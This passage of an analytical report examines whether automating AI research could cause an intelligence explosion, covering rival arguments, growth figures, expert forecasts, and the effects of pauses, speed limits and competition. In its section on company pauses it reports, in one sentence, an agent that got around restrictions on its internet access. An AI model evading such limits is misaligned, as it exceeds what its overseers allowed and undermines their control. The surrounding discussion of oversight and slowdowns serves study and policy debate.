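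This part of the reply succeeds, but Yudkowsky's reply about the environment is less complete. He points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go in three days by playing against itself. A computer can simulate Go perfectly from its rules, but no such simulation exists for a human body or an economy. He adds that civilisation also taught itself, by "a certain sort of self-play", but that took thousands of years and constant contact with the physical world.

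Chollet's point about knowledge outside the brain is somewhat weaker than it was in 2017, because language models train on much of what civilisation has written down. They can also add to it. Genewein and colleagues describe a cultural form of self-improvement in which one system saves a proof, a tool or a set of notes, and later systems use it instead of redoing the work. Human culture grows in the same way, but a person needs years to absorb even a small part of it.

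*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) makes a related distinction between intelligence, which belongs to an individual, and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, including by using technology. Someone with a microscope can solve problems that a cleverer person without one can't. Judging whether a system is superhuman at biology therefore requires knowing which laboratories it can use.

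### Hanson: progress is the sum of many small contributions

In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson argued that progress comes mostly from many small contributions across the economy, so a single project is unlikely to get far ahead of everyone else. The same reasoning counts against the sixth claim, because if skill in law, farming and chemistry consists of thousands of separate pieces of know-how, one better algorithm won't provide them all.

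Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, gives figures for the United States that provide some support for this view. Between 1988 and 2022, output per hour of work grew by about 1.9 percent a year. Private and public research together contributed about 0.4 percentage points of that, or a fifth. About half came from giving workers more and better equipment, and much of the rest from things like better management, learning on the job and the spread of good practice.

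There are two good replies to Hanson. First, a general learning method can replace a lot of accumulated know-how. AlphaGo Zero had a much simpler design than its predecessor and no built-in human knowledge of how to play, yet it played better. Language models learn law and chemistry by the same training method, so improving that method can help with both. Second, AI systems could make and share small contributions much faster than people do. If one copy learns a useful trick in a factory, its developer may be able to give the trick to every other copy, while among people it might take years to spread.

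But a copy of the AI can learn the trick only if it is working in the factory. Where a field depends on this kind of know-how, AI has to work in the field before it can surpass the people there. A company that used all its chips for AI research would learn little about farming, for example.

### Erdil and Barnett: broad automation matters more than research

Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI will transform the economy mainly by doing ordinary work. The United States spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so automating ordinary work should create far more value than automating research. They also expect ordinary work to be automated first, because research takes more than abstract reasoning. Of 14 tasks that an occupational survey lists for medical scientists, they judged that reasoning alone is enough for only six, and only one of those six is among the five most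 important. The others include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. They argue that by the time AI can do all of that, it will already have taken over a large share of more routine jobs.

A response on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, gives several reasons, besides the companies' detailed records of their own work, why AI research in particular might come early:

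- AI researchers earn high salaries, so replacing them is worthwhile even while AI systems are expensive to run.
- The best ideas matter much more than the number of bad ones, so research can make use of a system that is often wrong. Surgery can't.
- Few regulations require a human to do the work.

Medical science is also a poor guide to AI research, which involves no toxic materials or tissue samples.

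So far, events fit the response better. Claude already leads part of Anthropic's AI research, while most executives in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite had seen no effect from AI on their firms. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent over the next three years. But this evidence comes from partial automation, so it doesn't settle an argument about full automation. In October 2026, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI still wrote that AI could "not yet" automate AI research.

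If Erdil and Barnett are right that research needs a wide range of abilities, that supports the sixth claim, because a system that could do all of AI research would already be good at most other work. They disagree with the argument about where the acceleration comes from and how suddenly it happens. In the LessWrong discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, one of the two accepts that AI will eventually match or surpass people in virtually every domain.

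If AI research is automated early, AI will probably surpass the best mathematicians and programmers well before it surpasses the best experimental biologists or managers. The length of the delay depends largely on whether automated researchers find ways for AI to learn from much less data. If they do, the delay might be months in fields with plentiful records of past work. Otherwise, it could easily be a decade or more in fields where each result takes years.

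### Routes that do not depend on self-improvement

Superintelligence could arrive even if the feedback loop stays narrow or stops. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from general AI to superintelligence, only one of which is recursive self-improvement.

| Route | How it would work | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Companies keep increasing computing power, data and model size | Whether more of the same brings new abilities, and how long companies can pay for it |
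| New paradigm | Researchers replace or greatly change today's way of building models | Nobody can predict when this will happen |
| Collectives | Many AI systems work together as a company, a research field or a market | Whether groups of similar systems achieve much more than their members |
| Recursive self-improvement | AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems | Whether progress explodes or soon levels off |

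The routes can operate at the same time and help each other. New chips would benefit all of them, for instance.

Scaling is the easiest to quantify. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute kept growing tenfold a year for another decade, a company could run ten billion copies of a system for every one it can run today, which is more copies than there are people on Earth. They find it hard to deny that billions of human-level systems, each running much faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence.

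Superiority is plausible for work that a large group of AI systems can divide up, but less so for work that no single copy can do. Such groups would do better if their members specialised, as people do, but Genewein and colleagues note that specialisation in today's groups of agents is often superficial. AI groups would still have some advantages over human organisations. For example, an AI chief executive could talk to every employee, so the company would need fewer layers of management.

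Scaling and collectives make superintelligence more likely in the long run, but they give less reason to expect it soon after general AI. Scaling depends on factories, power stations and investors. Collectives could form faster because they don't need a new model, but they need enough chips to run on. A new paradigm could arrive next year or in 30 years.

### Being superhuman and changing the world

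A system could outperform people in every field and still change the world slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology". Genewein and colleagues summarise this as the idea that general AI might have profound effects, but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and slow enough for societies to adapt without great disruption. Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their case on how long organisations take to adopt an invention and rearrange their work around it.

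The best reply is that an AI company can use its models in its own research before anyone else adopts them. Slow adoption elsewhere could therefore stop the feedback loop only by reducing the revenue that pays for chips. Falling costs should also speed up adoption. If the cost of a fixed amount of AI work fell fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues conservatively assume, a job that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and under $1,000 in ten. But the objection still holds for hospitals, courts and building sites, where the price of AI is often not the main obstacle.

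The effect on other sciences would vary in the same way. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many automated researchers for the same money after little more than a year. The chip industry needed decades to expand its research staff that much. AI could make up for decades of growing difficulty almost at once in fields limited mainly by how much thinking researchers can do, but it would help much less in fields limited mainly by how long experiments take.

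Erdil and Barnett's growth figures give a rough idea of the scale. If superhuman researchers made research contribute ten times as much to US productivity and nothing else changed, output per hour would grow by about 5.5 percent a year instead of 1.9, doubling in 13 years instead of 37. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but not an overnight transformation. Growth much faster than this would require AI to do ordinary work as well, including building more machines.

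Some goals may be out of reach however intelligent the system is. Genewein and colleagues stress that superintelligence would not be all-knowing or all-powerful, and might not be able to cure ageing or restore the climate.

A system could also change the world quickly without being superintelligent. According to the forum response to Erdil and Barnett, automating research in a few areas, such as chip design, cyberattack and weapons, might do more for a country's power than faster growth across its whole economy. Cyberattacks need no factories or clinical trials. A system that found flaws in common software faster than people could install fixes could do enormous damage within days, even if it knew no more biology than a good student.

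## Compare the result with forecasts and with deliberate slowdowns

In the growth models, the first three years' worth of progress after full automation would take between a few months and about three years. Expert opinion can help check that range only if the experts are predicting the same thing. Most of them predict when AI will reach some milestone, not how fast it will improve afterwards.

Expert forecasts are also a weaker check on the model if both are based on the same evidence. Davidson and Houlden based their starting speed mostly on AI researchers' guesses, so similar guesses from other AI researchers would add little support.

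### A forecast of speed

The closest match is a pilot survey that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record at forecasting world events) estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration, in which effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent.

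Both figures are much lower than the 57 percent of Davidson and Houlden's simulations that produced three years of progress within one year, but the simulations start from full automation, while the forecasters also had to consider whether automation would come in time. Assuming only automated research could cause such an acceleration, the experts' 20 percent would be consistent with the simulations if they gave timely automation a 35 percent chance (0.35 × 0.57 = 0.20).

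METR also asked the forecasters to suppose that a panel of experts had agreed that AI could replace human researchers. On that assumption, the expert forecasters thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, which roughly matches the simulations. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. There were only eight expert forecasters, so replacing one or two of them could have changed the median noticeably.

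The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. The survey covered four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18 percent for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. A gap remained even when the forecasts assumed a tenfold acceleration. The superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to hinder such extreme changes.

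All these answers came before anyone had measured an acceleration. If the whole industry moved at twice the old pace in 2027, roughly as Anthropic did by October 2026, it would have to move at four times the old pace in 2028 to meet METR's definition.

### Forecasts of dates

Most of the commonly quoted forecasts are about dates. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, based a widely reported one on public benchmarks in *Import AI 455* (2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, published its latest forecast in November. In that forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues responded to METR's findings at Anthropic. The blogger thezvi thought they had gone slightly too far, in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a larger panel in the spring for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The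 Indian Express reports that OpenAI has a target.

| Source | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | An AI system that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved | At least 60 percent by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI | Likely in 2027 |
| thezvi | The same event | A little under 50 percent in 2027 |
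| Lifland and colleagues | AI that beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |
| OpenAI | An AI researcher that can advance deep learning and safety research | Target of March 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI that beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

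Only two of these events are close to superintelligence, and the forecasts for them are more than 20 years apart. The November forecasters had seen METR's report and the panel hadn't, but that can hardly explain the whole difference. The panel's condition is also demanding because it covers every occupation, so a single one that is hard to automate would delay the date.

The event Clark forecasts is much weaker, because a system could build its successor without people and still take as long as people do. He expects that even an uncreative AI could improve itself, though more slowly than one with new ideas. In one benchmark he uses as evidence, agents fine-tuned small language models and scored 25 to 28 percent, well below the 51 percent for versions made by human teams. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* adds that Clark gives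 the event a 30 percent chance of happening by 2027.

Even fully automating AI research might change the pace of progress very little. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* starts from Amodei's estimate of the yearly gain in efficiency and considers several outcomes. In a pessimistic one, automated researchers increase that gain by only 20 percent because people were already finding most of the useful improvements. In an extreme one, automation increases it tenfold.

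OpenAI's date is a target, not a neutral forecast. The company can also judge for itself whether it has met its targets. It had aimed to build an automated research "intern" by September 2026, and in *Research acceleration* (2026) it announced that, by its own measurements, it had done so.

The AI Futures Project is the only one of these sources to forecast both the automation of research and something like superintelligence. If research is automated in 2027 and the second milestone has a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, the gap between them may well be less than a year. That agrees with the faster end of the calculated range. But one of the methods Lifland and colleagues used is a simple model by Davidson, so the forecast is not fully independent of the calculation.

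### What researchers said in interviews

Interviews can show why people disagree. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, and nine were at universities. The rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

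Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over research. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 raised technical limits as a reason to doubt explosive growth. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate.

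Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements. University researchers more often saw major obstacles that would require new concepts. The company researchers had seen the fast progress firsthand, and some recalled earlier objections that had turned out to be wrong. But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, which benefit when investors believe in it too. University researchers face social pressure against that belief, and one said that raising the subject could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

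The acceleration at Anthropic since then supports the company researchers' view that better programming would speed up research. It doesn't settle whether AI can supply the ideas.

The shares are weak evidence about the field as a whole, because Field and colleagues looked for people who had worked on related topics and found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. Some counts are also uncertain. In the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies to increasingly reserve their most capable research systems for internal or government use, but in the results section, half of the 20 people with a clear answer did. The interviews also didn't produce probabilities or dates to compare with a model.

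### How earlier forecasts turned out

The AI Futures Project's published updates show how unstable such forecasts are. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. They considered that the most likely year, although their median dates were somewhat later.

By December, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) had moved the group's median for fully automated programming later by three to five years, mainly because of changes to the model rather than new evidence. Over about the next three months, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher has since moved from about 2030 to 2027. A forecast that moves by three years in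 a few months should have an uncertainty of at least several years.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that the world was moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. But many forecasts for 2026 underestimated progress. METR's figures imply that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic at least 1.7-fold. In the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4 percent. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold for the year, according to thezvi. In January, Ajeya Cotra of METR made predictions about AI programming that she soon considered "much too conservative", according to Planned Obsolescence.

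These misses make it hard to dismiss the November forecasts, but the forecasts are not independent of one another. Lifland and colleagues say METR's report influenced them more than any other source. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) extrapolates from the same report, though she had not seen the unredacted version. Her extrapolation, which she calls naive, gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. If the rise in Anthropic's scores turns out to be a single jump, all these forecasts will be wrong.

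Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also points out how small this circle is. Cotra, for example, is married to Paul Christiano, who now predicts much faster progress within a year or two. According to Mother Jones, even in this circle most people think the most extreme dangers are more likely a few years away than a few months.

### What a pause or a speed limit would do

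Nearly all these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The AI Futures Project was not clear about this until August 2026, when it decided to forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically possible. Its dates are therefore closer to the earliest plausible dates than to predictions of what companies and governments will allow.

The effect of a slowdown depends on its form. The table applies two policies to the earlier model of three years' worth of progress after full automation: a complete six-month pause, and a limit on AI progress to twice its recent pace.

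| Starting speed of software progress | No slowdown | Six-month pause | Limit of twice the recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 times | 2.5 months | 8.5 months | 18 months |
| 8 times (median) | 10 months | 16 months | 18 months |
| 2 times | 40 months | 46 months | 40 months |

A pause adds the same six months however fast progress would otherwise be, while a speed limit adds the most time when progress would be fastest and none when it would be slow anyway. This makes a speed limit attractive to people who don't know how fast progress will be.

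A speed limit is much harder to enforce, however, because somebody has to measure the speed. METR's estimate for Anthropic is too rough to show whether the company has passed its own twofold threshold. Cotra reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

Companies' pauses in 2026 were much narrower than the one in the table. OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. Anthropic stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

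These pauses can't have stopped progress for long. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October. *2027*, a personal blog post by therandomarchivist and so a weak source, says OpenAI published safety documentation for a newer model in mid-November.

A pause in training also leaves researchers free to improve the software, unless the pause covers their experiments too. When training starts again, the next model is late but better than it would have been, so the company makes up some of the lost time.

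### Competition

A pause by one company delays the best model in the world by no more than that company's lead. If the leader is three months ahead and pauses for six, a rival overtakes it halfway through the pause. The same is true for countries. The AI Futures Project cites an analysis that put Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones. If every American company stopped for a year and Chinese companies continued at their present pace, the best model in the world would not improve for about seven months. The delay could be longer if Chinese companies have been learning from American models and would slow down without them.

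Anthropic urged an industry-wide pause in June, while preparing to go public, according to Fortune (2026). On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. But METR found that Anthropic was moving at about twice its previous speed in the weeks around Amodei's appeal. KSL reported in November that Anthropic was about to sell shares in what could be the largest stock offering ever.

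This shows that a statement of support changes little by itself. The appeal may still have been sincere, because a company that believes a slowdown works only if everyone joins has little reason to start alone.

For a joint slowdown to last, each company must be able to check that the others are keeping to it. Anthropic's commitment includes bringing outside evaluators into the company, and Mother Jones reports that six METR staff are to get access similar to an employee's, but Anthropic still decides how much access they have. Competitors may also find it hard to see what they are agreeing to limit, since the best research systems can stay in internal use for months.

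The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed were split on fixed limits, or "red lines". One said that getting people to verify compliance would be "a nightmare". Another pointed out that a precise limit, such as a benchmark score, can easily fail to capture the danger it is supposed to represent. Almost all of them favoured more transparency, which would make an agreed limit easier to check, though it would not directly slow anything down.

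In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano argues that companies should probably slow down now, before such a system is complete. The slowdown would last until they have the security and oversight they need to slow down again later, when it matters most. Starting early makes sense if automation could shorten the critical period to months, because inspections and international agreements take longer than that to set up. But a slowdown that begins too early delays useful products, and public support for it may run out before the dangerous systems arrive.

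### Local opposition

People who live near planned data centres can also slow AI down, whether or not they care about superintelligence. Projects worth $85 billion were cancelled over three years, partly because of local opposition. That is about $28 billion a year, compared with the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI alone planned to spend on computing power in 2026. Some of the cancelled projects have probably gone ahead elsewhere, so the lost capacity is likely to be worth less than $85 billion.

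Such delays matter most before full automation, while AI progress still depends on more chips every year. After that, a software intelligence explosion could run in existing data centres. Opposition to new data centres would mainly slow the feedback loops that work through chip production and revenue.
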